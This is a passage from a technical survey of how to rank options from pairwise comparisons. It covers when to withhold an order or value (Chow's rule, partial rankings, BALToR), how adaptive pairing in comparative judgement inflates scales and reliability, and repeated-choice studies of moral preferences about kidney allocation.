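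Cheng and Hüllermeier compared the methods by how often they answered and how well their answers agreed with the true rankings. They report that their approach usually gave a better trade-off between the two and could reach a wider range of answer rates. Their paper shows results for one typical dataset, on vowel sounds, so it gives limited evidence of the size of the improvement on other data.

### Partial rankings from sparse data

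*Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) lets several options share a rank and a utility. Its prior draws the number of ranks uniformly from one to the number of options, then the size of each rank, and then the options in each. For three options, a single shared rank has a prior probability of 1/3, and each of the six strict orders has 1/18. The method starts with every option in its own rank, repeatedly merges neighboring ranks, and selects the most probable combination of ranks and utilities it finds.

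Applied to A, B and C with the proportions held at 80% and 60%, their criterion gives:

| Total choices | Partial ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | A, B and C tied |
| 40 | A, then B and C tied |
| 200 | A, then B, then C |

With the original twenty choices, this method is more cautious than Chow's rule at a cost of 0.1, because the prior favors ties and A's eight wins in ten do not outweigh it.

In one set of simulations, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley assigned each of 50 players one of three true utility levels and matched random pairs. With few matches per player, the method put everyone in one rank, however far apart the levels were. With more matches it recovered the true ranks, and it needed fewer matches when the levels were farther apart. The ordinary model produced a complete ranking even from the sparsest data.

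They also simulated 150 players whose utilities all differed. The partial ranking had the higher posterior probability when matches were scarce, but the ordinary model overtook it sharply as matches accumulated. The ordinary model's order agreed better with the true order throughout. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley therefore advise fitting both models and comparing their posterior probabilities.

On 22 real datasets, this comparison favored partial rankings in nine cases and the ordinary model in thirteen. The result can depend on how much data there is per entry. With 7,438 international football matches spread over 2,204 entries, apparently one for each team in each year, the method found a single rank. When the same matches were pooled over the decade into 288 teams, it found six ranks, and the comparison now favored the ordinary model.

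The method can also be too coarse. It divided 587 Scrabble players into only two ranks, despite about 80 games per player. The ordinary model's posterior probability was $e^{86}$ times as high.

Readers should not treat a shared rank as evidence of equal ability. In data on 1,272 professional tennis players, the strongest 15 occupied three ranks, while more than 84% of all players shared the lowest. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley attribute this to knockout tournaments, in which strong players advance and play one another, while weaker players leave after a few matches. Many players in the lowest rank probably differ widely in ability, but their matches provide too little evidence to rank them separately. The method also reports only its best partial ranking, so a reader can't see how close two players came to receiving different ranks.

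### A fixed answer rate

Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstaining, which is often hard to set. An organization may instead know how many doubtful pairs its staff can review. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026) start from a minimum answer rate and look for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the pairs it answers. They prove that the best rule answers the pairs with the lowest chance of error until it reaches the required rate. If a rule answered a riskier pair and withheld a safer one, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing the answer rate.

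Their method, BALToR, takes an existing ranking program and works as follows:

1. Convert the program's scores into probabilities that one item ranks higher, that the other does, or that they tie, using a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian formula with an extra parameter for ties.
2. Estimate the chance of error for each pair in a calibration set, for instance as one minus the largest of the three probabilities.
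3. Set the threshold at the value below which the required share of calibration pairs falls.
4. Answer new pairs below the threshold and withhold the rest.

In the A, B, C example, the estimated chance of error is 0.26 for B against C and 0.04 for each of the other two pairs, so a rule with an answer rate of two thirds would withhold only the order of B and C.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on four collections of search results, with target answer rates from 99% down to 70%. The largest had more than 30,000 queries with about 125 documents each, and the smallest had 106 queries on medical literature. Actual answer rates stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the target on three collections and about 0.2 points on the fourth. Accuracy rose as the answer rate fell, but stayed flat when the program withheld pairs at random. The mix of pair types answered barely changed. In one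 collection, true ties made up 71.8% to 72.5% of the answered pairs at every target.

The choice of uncertainty measure affected accuracy. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, withholding the pairs with the highest entropy gave lower accuracy than withholding pairs at random. Entropy and the largest probability rank pairs in the same order when there are only two outcomes, but can rank them differently when ties are possible. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have higher entropy than 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though the best guess is more likely to be right with the first set.

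A fixed answer rate limits the reviewers' workload but does not guarantee reliable answers. With twenty options and a rate of 80%, the rule orders 152 of the 190 pairs even if the data barely distinguish any of them, and it withholds the other 38 even if the data are good enough to order them safely.

### Thin data and close calls

The next table applies three of these methods to single pairs with different records. The intervals and Chow's rule use a Beta(1,1) prior.

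| Wins for the first option | Order if the choice rate exceeds 70% | Chow's rule, cost 0.1 | Partial ranking | 95% interval for the choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | No order | No order | Tied | 9% to 91% |
| 500 of 1,000 | No order | No order | Tied | 47% to 53% |
| 3 of 3 | First above second | First above second | Tied | 40% to 99% |
| 550 of 1,000 | No order | First above second | First above second | 52% to 58% |

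All three methods treat one win in two comparisons the same as 500 wins in 1,000. Only the interval shows that the items in the second pair are nearly equal, while the first pair has too few comparisons to tell.

The choice-rate threshold detects close calls but ignores the amount of data, so it can order a pair after three choices and withhold an order after a thousand. BALToR shares this weakness when it uses scores without their standard errors, because the scores alone don't show how much data they are based on. Ferrara and colleagues say that their method is meant for ambiguous pairs and leave unfamiliar items to future work. Chow's rule accounts for the amount of data, but its result depends on the prior. With a Beta(5,5) prior, three wins in three choices give a probability of 0.81 that the first option has the higher utility, and the rule withholds the order.

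A rule from Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, can separate thin data from close calls. Their data come from people who may answer "I can't decide". In their model, a person gives that answer when the difference in utility, including the noise, lies within a margin $\lambda$, which the analyst estimates along with the utilities. The estimated margin has its own error, so they also calculate a higher and a lower threshold:

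$$\hat\lambda\pm3\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat\delta\log(n+1)}{N}},$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $N$ is the number of answers, and $\hat\delta$ is the largest estimated variance among the parameters. An estimated gap above the higher threshold supports an order, and one below the lower threshold supports a verdict of "too close". Gaps between the thresholds are unresolved, and this region widens as the number of answers falls. In simulations with 20 options and 10,000 answers, every pair that fell below the lower threshold was truly within the margin.

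Xu and colleagues also tested the basic margin, without the two extra thresholds, on 9,589 judgments by 91 people about which of two photographs showed the older person. On held-out judgments, their Bradley–Terry version ordered about 90% of the pairs that had a clear answer and got about 87% of those right. Versions of the earlier thresholding method were about as accurate but ordered at most 86% of the pairs.

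### When the model fits badly

No rule based on intervals alone can detect a false model. In the three-group population from the previous section, 60% of people choose A over B, but with 10,000 choices on each pair, Chow's rule would place B above A at almost any threshold for withholding.

A simple check compares each pair's direct record with the estimate from the rest of the network. In this population, the direct choices put A ahead of B by 0.41, while the comparisons through C put B ahead by 1.79. If the two estimates differ by several standard errors, the analyst should withhold the model's order and report the direct rate. The twenty-choice example contains no loop of comparisons, so the analyst cannot use this check there.

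### Options that may not be comparable

A model can also fit badly because the options are incommensurable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not the other. For example, a person might find neither a career in law nor a career in music better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make the legal career better. If she still finds neither better after the raise, the two careers were not equal.

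Raz takes such options to be incomparable, so reasons do not settle the choice. Ruth Chang disagrees in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She starts with a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She argues that a small improvement in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

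Her argument relies on applying the principle about small improvements many times, and the same kind of repeated reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a single grain of sand is a heap. Other philosophers hold that one option is better but we can't tell which, or that "better" is vague in such cases. Under any of these views, the analyst should not report the two careers as tied, because a reader would then expect a small raise to settle the choice between them.

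Forced choices can reveal this pattern but not its cause. Suppose the person chooses the better-paid legal job over the original one 99% of the time and chooses music over each legal job half the time. The commuter choosing between a car and two buses, one of which gives out a coin, produced the same rates. In that case the explanation was that the buses were nearly identical, and nothing suggested that a bus and a car are incomparable.

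Letting people decline to choose gives more information, but they decline for different reasons. Xu and colleagues collected 11,012 answers about which of two universities people would rather attend, and 1,603 of these were "I can't decide". Some people gave that answer because they didn't know one or both of the universities. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why their method was less accurate on this dataset, where it got about 76% of the pairs it ordered right. They also use "incomparable" for options too similar to separate, which is almost the opposite of Raz's meaning.

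A model with a margin can also pass Raz's test. Suppose the margin is 1, there is no noise, and the utilities are 0 for the legal job, 0.5 for the musical career, and 1.1 for a better-paid legal job. The better-paid job beats the original, but neither legal job is far enough from the musical career to give an order. Adding a second noticeable raise can distinguish the two explanations. Each noticeable raise adds more than 1 unit, so the best-paid legal job is more than 2 units above the original, and the musical career can't be within 1 unit of both. If the person still can't order the musical career against any of the three legal jobs, a single scale with a fixed margin is wrong.

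An analyst who expects such cases can model the preference as a partial order. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) notes that most statistical ranking models assume an underlying complete order. It describes a partial order as a kind of mixture of all the complete orders that respect it. If A is above both B and C, and B and C are incomparable, the mixture contains A > B > C and A > C > B. In pairwise choices, incomparability between B and C can look the same as indifference, so the analyst would still need questions about small improvements to distinguish the two.

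### When to report a single value

A utility has meaning only relative to a reference, so a rule for single values should apply to the difference in utility between an option and a named reference option. Under squared error, the best estimate of this difference is the posterior mean, and its expected loss is the posterior variance. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the analyst should then report the value only if this variance is below the penalty for abstaining. The penalty can differ between options, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the case.

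In practice, a maximum interval width is easier to choose than a loss. Suppose a decision requires knowing the utility difference to within 1, which fixes the odds to within a factor of 2.7. In the twenty-choice example, the interval for A minus C is ±2, so the analyst should rank A above C but give no value for the difference. Reaching ±1 would take about 80 choices in the same proportions.

Width alone is not a safe criterion, because a strong prior can make an interval narrow without any data. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the difference gives an interval of ±0.98 before anyone answers a question. A practical rule is therefore to report a value only if all of these hold:

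- Chains of wins run both ways between the option and the reference.
- The interval is no wider than the decision allows.
- The estimate changes by only a small part of the allowed width under two or three reasonable priors.
- The data show no serious misfit in the comparisons that link the two options.

D fails this rule even with a generous width, because it never lost to A. Its estimated lead over A also depends heavily on the prior. A pair in which one item won 80 of 100 comparisons passes at ±1, because its interval is about ±0.5 and reasonable priors barely change the estimate. The limit on prior sensitivity is a judgment call, but the analyst should set it before seeing the results.

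### The cost of abstaining too often

Cheng and Hüllermeier point out that a model can avoid every mistake by refusing every question, so an accuracy figure means little without the answer rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), drawing on Chow's later work, explains that stricter thresholds bring diminishing returns. If the threshold is a 10% chance of error, withholding ten pairs near it prevents one mistake on average, but if the threshold is 1%, preventing one mistake takes a hundred.

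With twenty options and ten near-even comparisons for each, the standard error of a typical utility difference is about 0.89. If the true utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, Chow's rule with a flat prior orders roughly half of the 190 pairs when it withholds any order with more than a 0.1 probability of error, and a fifth when the limit is 0.01. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 withholds about fifty more orders, about four of which would have been wrong.

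Someone may still have to decide the withheld pairs. Ferrara and colleagues assume that human reviewers decide them correctly, but acknowledge that this may be false. If a reviewer makes mistakes, the expected loss from abstaining is at least the reviewer's error rate plus the cost of the reviewer's time. The model has a 26% chance of being wrong about B and C, so a reviewer who errs on 30% of such pairs would do worse than the model's guess, even if the review were free.

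## Simulations of adaptively chosen comparisons

Adaptive scheduling uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, avoiding questions whose answers are almost certain so that the same number of answers provides more information. It often gives the right order sooner, but it can also make the options look much further apart, and the ranking much more reliable, than they are.

### Why designers pair similar options

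A comparison's information, $p(1-p)$, is highest when the two options are evenly matched. Suppose utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a spread that Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, consider realistic for student work. A randomly drawn pair then provides 0.12 units of information on average, about half the maximum of 0.25, so perfect matching could cut the number of comparisons roughly in half.

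Most of the evidence comes from comparative judgement, a grading method in which teachers or examiners choose the better of two pieces of work. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the adaptive version that he and others developed at Goldsmiths, University of London. In one trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons among 357 design portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs.

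The first four rounds used Swiss pairing, a method from chess tournaments that pairs portfolios at random in the first round and then pairs those with the same number of wins. After those rounds, the program estimated utilities and looked for pairs whose utilities differed by about 0.67, which means odds of 2 to 1. Comparing such a pair still gives 90% as much information as comparing an evenly matched pair, and the judges found the choices manageable.

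Studies that used the method reported very high reliability. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97, where 1 is perfect, for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

### How early luck stretches the scale

If judges compare forty identical essays by flipping coins, the first round produces twenty winners and twenty losers. If the program then pairs these winners only with each other and the losers only with each other, the winners will have won every comparison between the two groups. By Ford's condition, the estimated gap between the groups is then infinite, however many rounds follow. With random pairing, about half of the later comparisons would be between the groups, each group would win about half of those, and the estimated gap would shrink.

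Swiss pairing is less extreme, because an early loser that starts winning soon meets early winners with the same record. But it still spreads the estimates too far apart. Suppose an essay wins 15 of its 20 comparisons. If its opponents all have a utility of 0, its estimated utility is $\ln 3 = 1.1$. If they have an estimated utility of 1.1, because they also won often, its estimate is 2.2. Adaptive pairing tends to match lucky essays with other lucky essays, so an essay's estimate includes its opponents' luck as well as its own.

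The fitting formula does not cause this problem. Hamilton and Tawn split the probability of a whole record into two factors:

$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\;\times\;\prod_{r}P(\text{pairs in round } r \mid \text{earlier answers}).$$

The second factor does not depend on the utilities, because the program picks pairs using only the answers it has seen. The same record therefore gives the same maximum likelihood estimate under either kind of schedule. But adaptive scheduling changes how often each record occurs, making records with extreme estimates more common.

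Coin tosses show the same effect. If someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times, the share of heads averages 50%. If she stops at the first head, it averages 69%, even though she calculates the share in the same way.

### Why reliability looks too high

The usual measure of reliability in this field is scale separation reliability (SSR). Write $V$ for the variance of the estimated utilities and $E$ for the average squared standard error. Then

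$$\text{SSR}=\frac{V-E}{V},$$

which researchers interpret as the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences. If $V$ is 4 and $E$ is 1, SSR is 0.75. If luck stretches the scale so that $V$ becomes 9 while $E$ stays at 1, SSR rises to 0.89, although the ranking is no more accurate.

The standard errors don't grow enough to compensate. The program pairs essays with similar estimated utilities, so nearly every comparison has an estimated win probability near one half and counts as giving close to the maximum information.

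In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data, when the correct value is zero. Researchers had borrowed SSR from the Rasch model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry but is used for test answers. *Scale separation reliability* reports that nobody had systematically checked whether the measure still meant the same thing when applied to comparisons.

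Kinnear, Jones and Davies name split-halves reliability as the other widely used measure in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. It compares the scales that two groups of judges produce. This measure is harder to inflate because, if the groups work on separate schedules and decide by coin flip, their scales will agree only by chance.

### Four penalties under random and Swiss pairing

Hamilton and Tawn tested whether a better fitting method could undo the stretching. They simulated 100 options whose true utilities had a standard deviation of 2 and followed one of three distributions: normal, skewed or two-peaked. Each option appeared once in each of 20 rounds, which makes 1,000 comparisons. The comparison platform No More Marking told them it normally asks schools for this number. They paired options either randomly or by the Swiss method, and simulated 1,000 assessments for each of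 the six combinations of distribution and pairing method.

They fitted every assessment with four penalties. Each one changes the score equation to

$$\text{wins of } i + a_i = \text{expected wins of } i,$$

where $a_i$ is negative for strong options and positive for weak ones, so that it pulls the estimates together, much as a prior does.

| Penalty | Adjustment $a_i$ | Constant used |
|---|---|---|
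| ε-adjustment | $\varepsilon\,(1-2\times$ share of its comparisons that $i$ won$)$ | 0.3 |
| α-adjustment | $\alpha\,(1-2\times$ average predicted chance of $i$ against every other option$)$ | 0.3 |
| Dummy item | $c\,(1-2\times$ predicted chance of $i$ against an imaginary option of utility 0$)$ | 0.25 |
| Firth's correction | $\tfrac12\sum_j h_{ij}(1-2p_{ij})$ | none |

The α-adjustment is the same as adding $\alpha/(n-1)$ imaginary wins in each direction to every pair of the $n$ options. In Firth's correction, $h_{ij}$ is the leverage of a pair, which is its information multiplied by the variance of the estimated gap. The ε-adjustment appears to be the most common penalty in comparative judgement, because the software behind No More Marking uses it.

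For each option, Hamilton and Tawn calculated the bias (the average of the estimate minus the true utility) and the average absolute error. With random pairing, all four penalties kept both small. With Swiss pairing, all four placed strong options too high and weak options too low, but only the α-adjustment kept the bias and error reasonably small. Its estimates had a standard deviation close to the true value of 2, while the other three penalties produced standard deviations that were too large. With the α-adjustment, only a few options at the ends of the scale were still placed too far out.

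The ε-adjustment fails because it uses the share of wins, which is a poor measure of strength when every option is compared with others of similar strength. For example, an option with a utility of 4 might win 60% of its comparisons against close rivals. The ε-adjustment then removes 0.06 of a win. Under the model, this option's average chance of winning against the whole field is about 92%, so the α-adjustment removes 0.25 of a win, about four times as much.

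This argument doesn't explain why the dummy item did badly, since the dummy item would remove 0.24 of a win from the same option. Hamilton and Tawn offer a more tentative explanation. The α-adjustment favors solutions in which pairs are close together, and its effect across pairs resembles the pattern of pairs that Swiss pairing brings together. The dummy item favors solutions in which every option is close to zero, which fits that pattern less well. The constants may also matter, because the simulation tested only one value for each penalty.

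### The same essays with real examiners

Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real judging. Vitello and Bramley tested adaptive judging with real examiners in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017), and published the full study in 2019. Eighteen examiners compared 150 English essays from an exam for 16-year-olds under an adaptive schedule, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing.

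SSR was higher for the adaptive comparisons alone than for all the data together, although the combined data had more than twice as many comparisons per essay. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the data with each penalty and calculated the standard deviation of the estimated utilities:

| Fitting method | Adaptive | Random | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | no finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
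| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item, 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive data imply odds of about 100 to 1 between two essays one standard deviation apart. The combined data imply less than 5 to 1. The fitting method barely changes the estimates from the combined data but greatly changes those from the adaptive data.

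An α of 0.3, which worked in the simulation, was too weak for the adaptive essays, and 0.5 was too strong for the random ones. Hamilton and Tawn suggest that the adaptive schedule used here matched essays more closely than Swiss pairing does. They also compared estimates for the 20 essays with values from the combined data, where each essay had about 45 comparisons. The α-adjusted estimates were closest, but the combined data include the adaptive comparisons, so the benchmark isn't fully independent.

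Hamilton and Tawn report that these findings led the platform Digital Assess to make its scheduling less adaptive and No More Marking to stop investigating an adaptive scheme. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* assures users of another adaptive product that its results are now "both efficient and genuinely reliable", but a vendor's assurance is weak evidence.

### Correcting the bias by simulation

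Since no single penalty strength suits every schedule, Hamilton and Tawn propose measuring the stretch and subtracting it. Their method is a bootstrap, which treats the first estimates as the truth and checks how far the procedure distorts them:

1. Fit the model to the real answers, with any of the penalties.
2. Simulate a new assessment from the fitted utilities. Keep the real first round of pairs, which did not depend on any answer, and let the scheduling program choose the later rounds from the simulated answers.
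3. Fit the model to the simulated answers in the same way.
4. Repeat this many times, average each option's simulated estimates, and subtract the average excess from the original estimate.

If an option's original estimate is 3.0 and its simulated estimates average 3.8, the procedure exaggerates by 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 2.2.

Hamilton and Tawn tested the correction on 100 simulated assessments for each of the six combinations, with 40 repetitions for each assessment. With Swiss pairing, it reduced bias almost to zero and error substantially for every distribution of true utilities and every starting penalty tested. It helped little with random pairing. The repetitions also provide intervals, but Hamilton and Tawn show only one example, which can't establish the intervals' coverage.

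The bootstrap requires the exact scheduling algorithm, and Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the real essays because the algorithm's details were unpublished. For such data they tentatively recommend the α-adjustment with a constant of 0.5. An organization that schedules comparisons adaptively should therefore publish its algorithm along with the answers.

### When random questions do as well

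All these simulations assume that each option has a fixed utility. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and two others. Its example is choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. A program learns how much weight a person gives to features such as years of life gained, and uses the weights to predict new choices. The program doesn't estimate a separate utility for each option, so the study is about adaptive questioning in general rather than the Bradley–Terry model.

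The simulations used 50 people for each condition, with 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons per person, and tested predictions on 1,000 further comparisons. One adaptive method asked about the pair closest to the program's current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question with the greatest expected information about the person's preferences. A non-adaptive method asked about random pairs.

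In the first set of simulations, the simulated people changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, as real people sometimes do when they face unfamiliar moral questions. Some, for example, began to use only their most important feature, and others switched to entirely new weights. Both adaptive methods did better than random questions until the change. When people with five features switched to using only the most important one after 10 comparisons, the Bayesian method was ahead again within about 10 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session, because they had chosen their early questions to measure preferences that the person no longer held.

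The second set of simulations used preferences that the program could not represent. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favoring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age. Under these rules, random questions did at least as well as the adaptive methods when there were few features, and the Bayesian method had only a marginal advantage after 30 comparisons when there were many. When people mostly used simple weights, with a few interactions between features, adaptive questions still did better than random ones. Their advantage shrank as people relied on more features that were not in the program's data.

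The third set added noise, and the results depended on its source. If the noise affected only the final comparison of two utilities, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the Bayesian method beat random questions even when the noise was large. If people's weights fluctuated from one question to the next, adaptive questions helped only when the fluctuations were small. Fluctuating weights add more noise to pairs whose features differ more, so closeness in estimated utility is no longer a good guide to how informative a question will be.

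### The case for adaptive scheduling

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for choosing pairs adaptively. Its co-author Chris Wheadon of No More Marking also co-wrote the 2015 warning about inflated reliability. The researchers simulated 5 to 25 options with 5 to 30 comparisons per option, at five levels of noise, and ran each setting 50 times. They measured accuracy by the share of pairs in the wrong order.

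At low and moderate noise, the best of six methods was to ask about the pair whose order was most uncertain. At the highest noise level, KG-SSR gave the most accurate order. This rule selects the pair whose next answer is expected to raise SSR the most. Adaptive methods are not automatically better than random ones, however. A rule that selected the pair whose next answer was expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranks came last.

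The Bayesian approach also addresses stretching. Since the schedule adds nothing to the likelihood, the same comparisons and results give the same posterior however the program chose the pairs. Credible intervals therefore keep their average coverage under adaptive scheduling, as long as the true utilities are drawn from the prior. This protection weakens if the prior allows much larger differences in utility than actually exist.

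Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of options and a correct model, the posterior concentrates on the true utilities under adaptive scheduling if every pair keeps receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons. Their best rules violate this condition. With 15 options and 450 comparisons, asking about the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the pairs, and KG-SSR covered 66%. Choosing the pair at random for a fifth of the comparisons raised these figures to 72% and 81%, and guarantees that every pair keeps recurring. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the purely adaptive versions ended up about as accurate or slightly more accurate. Random pairs are still a useful safeguard, because their selection doesn't depend on chance results in earlier comparisons.

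In another test, they replaced some answers with coin flips. With ten options, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, the median error was about 4% of pairs whether all the answers were genuine or only 70% were. They suggest using coin flips to save on expensive human judgments. This makes little sense, because leaving out those comparisons would save just as much without adding noise.

They also propose replacing SSR with posterior separation reliability, which is one minus the average posterior variance divided by the variance of the posterior means. It rose with accuracy in their simulations, but all the simulated options had real differences, so the results don't show whether it would stay low when options are identical and judges choose at random. Its scale also differs from that of SSR. Because the prior pulls the posterior means together, the new measure can be zero when half of the true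 variation has been recovered.

These results are compatible with those of Hamilton and Tawn, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the options on it. Adaptive scheduling can help a lot when someone needs only a ranking, but estimating utility differences or getting evidence that the ranking is reliable requires correcting for the schedule or collecting some comparisons at random.

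### What simulated judges leave out

In the simulations of Hamilton and Tawn and of Jayasinghe and colleagues, all judges answer according to the same true utilities, independently of earlier questions and without trying to influence the result. Real judges may disagree about what makes an essay good. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, list such disagreement among the conditions under which SSR may overstate reliability, along with certain adaptive algorithms and a true variance below 1.

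Adaptive scheduling may also change how people judge. It gives them one close comparison after another, and a tired examiner might start to choose at random or rely on handwriting. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the answer to a pair depends only on the two utilities, so a simulation based on it can't test for this. Keswani and colleagues took their three problems from research on real people, but they chose the size of each one themselves, so their results can't be used to estimate how often adaptive questions would fail in practice.

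Nobody knows real examiners' true utilities, so researchers can only check whether different schedules give similar scales. The 150 essays allow this check, but different examiners made the adaptive and random comparisons. Some of the difference between the two scales could therefore come from the examiners, although that would hardly explain a standard deviation that falls from 4.60 to 1.43 when only the penalty changes.

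## Repeated-choice experiments and surveys with people

The Bradley–Terry model allows a person's answers to vary but assumes that the chance of each answer stays the same. Testing this assumption requires asking the same person about the same pair repeatedly, which few surveys do. The best evidence comes from researchers at Duke University and their collaborators, who ask people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney.

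### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two patients. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

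Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Stability is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often.

| Pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
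|---|---|---|
| Study One, easy pairs | about 99% | about 99% |
| Study One, hard pairs | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Study Two, easy pairs | about 99% | about 99% |
| Study Two, hard pairs | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

Stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who chose by flipping a coin twenty times would average 59%. An average of 86% is therefore far from random, but two answers by the same person to the same hard pair still differ about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

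For the pair that split 53 to 47, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers would give the two patients nearly equal utilities, with a difference of 0.12. But a person who chooses one patient 86% of the time has a utility difference of 1.8, so the near-tie comes mainly from people disagreeing with one another.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score every patient. On the hard pairs of the second study, answers were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The model predicts this pattern, but the test is partly circular because the answers to the repeated pairs were also used to estimate the weights.

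In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by estimating the weights only from pairs that appeared once. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Answers were again less stable when the choice was close. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair went against their usual choice, depending on the pair.

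Haste does not seem to explain why people sometimes went against their usual choice. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, such answers took a median of 8 seconds on each hard pair, compared with 6 or 7 seconds for all answers. The number of features on which the patients differed doesn't explain much either. In one easy pair the patients differed on all five features, and people were still 99% stable.

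### Noise, a changed mind or no settled preference

The results so far are compatible with fixed utilities and noisy choices. To look for real changes in preference, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. When the researchers simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule without error, models from two sessions agreed on 89%. More than half of the disagreement would therefore arise even if nobody's preferences changed, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely.

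The simulated respondents made no noisy choices, so even a person with fixed utilities would fall short of 89% if their choices had ordinary noise. Boerstler and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide.

They also find it surprising that models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about six points less than two models of the same person. But each same-person model was fitted to a single session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. The extra error in the single-session models lowers the same-person agreement, so the six-point gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

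Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence of change. Agreement between models of the same person from different sessions fell as the time between the sessions grew (correlation −0.12). In three of four tests on the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, predictions also became less accurate as more questions passed since the model's training. Constant noise would not produce either trend. Some preferences therefore seem to change within two weeks, though the correlation is weak.

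They also report, less convincingly, that the same 153 people increasingly changed the importance they gave to each feature, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and amount of change. Their measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, even if the estimated weights fluctuate without a trend.

About half of the participants had relatively stable answers, and over the sessions they came to rely on fewer features. They may have grown tired and fallen back on the feature they cared about most, in which case an analyst should trust the early answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the late answers are the ones to trust. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

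How to interpret an interval computed from a single session depends on why people change their answers. If the changes are independent noise around fixed choice probabilities, the usual interval already allows for them, and asking more questions will narrow it.

If utilities drift from day to day, the interval describes only the day of the survey. Suppose the standard error of a utility difference is 0.5, and the difference itself varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error around the person's long-run average is 0.71, and a nominal 95% interval contains that average only 83% of the time. Asking more questions on the same day would reduce only the standard error. Spreading the original questions over five days would reduce the total error to about 0.55.

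Some people may have no settled preference and make up an answer based on whatever feature catches their attention. They then have no lasting utility to estimate, so the analyst should withhold a value, however narrow the interval is. Consistency within one session is weak evidence of a settled preference, because someone might improvise a rule in the first few questions, follow it for an hour, and improvise a different one next week.

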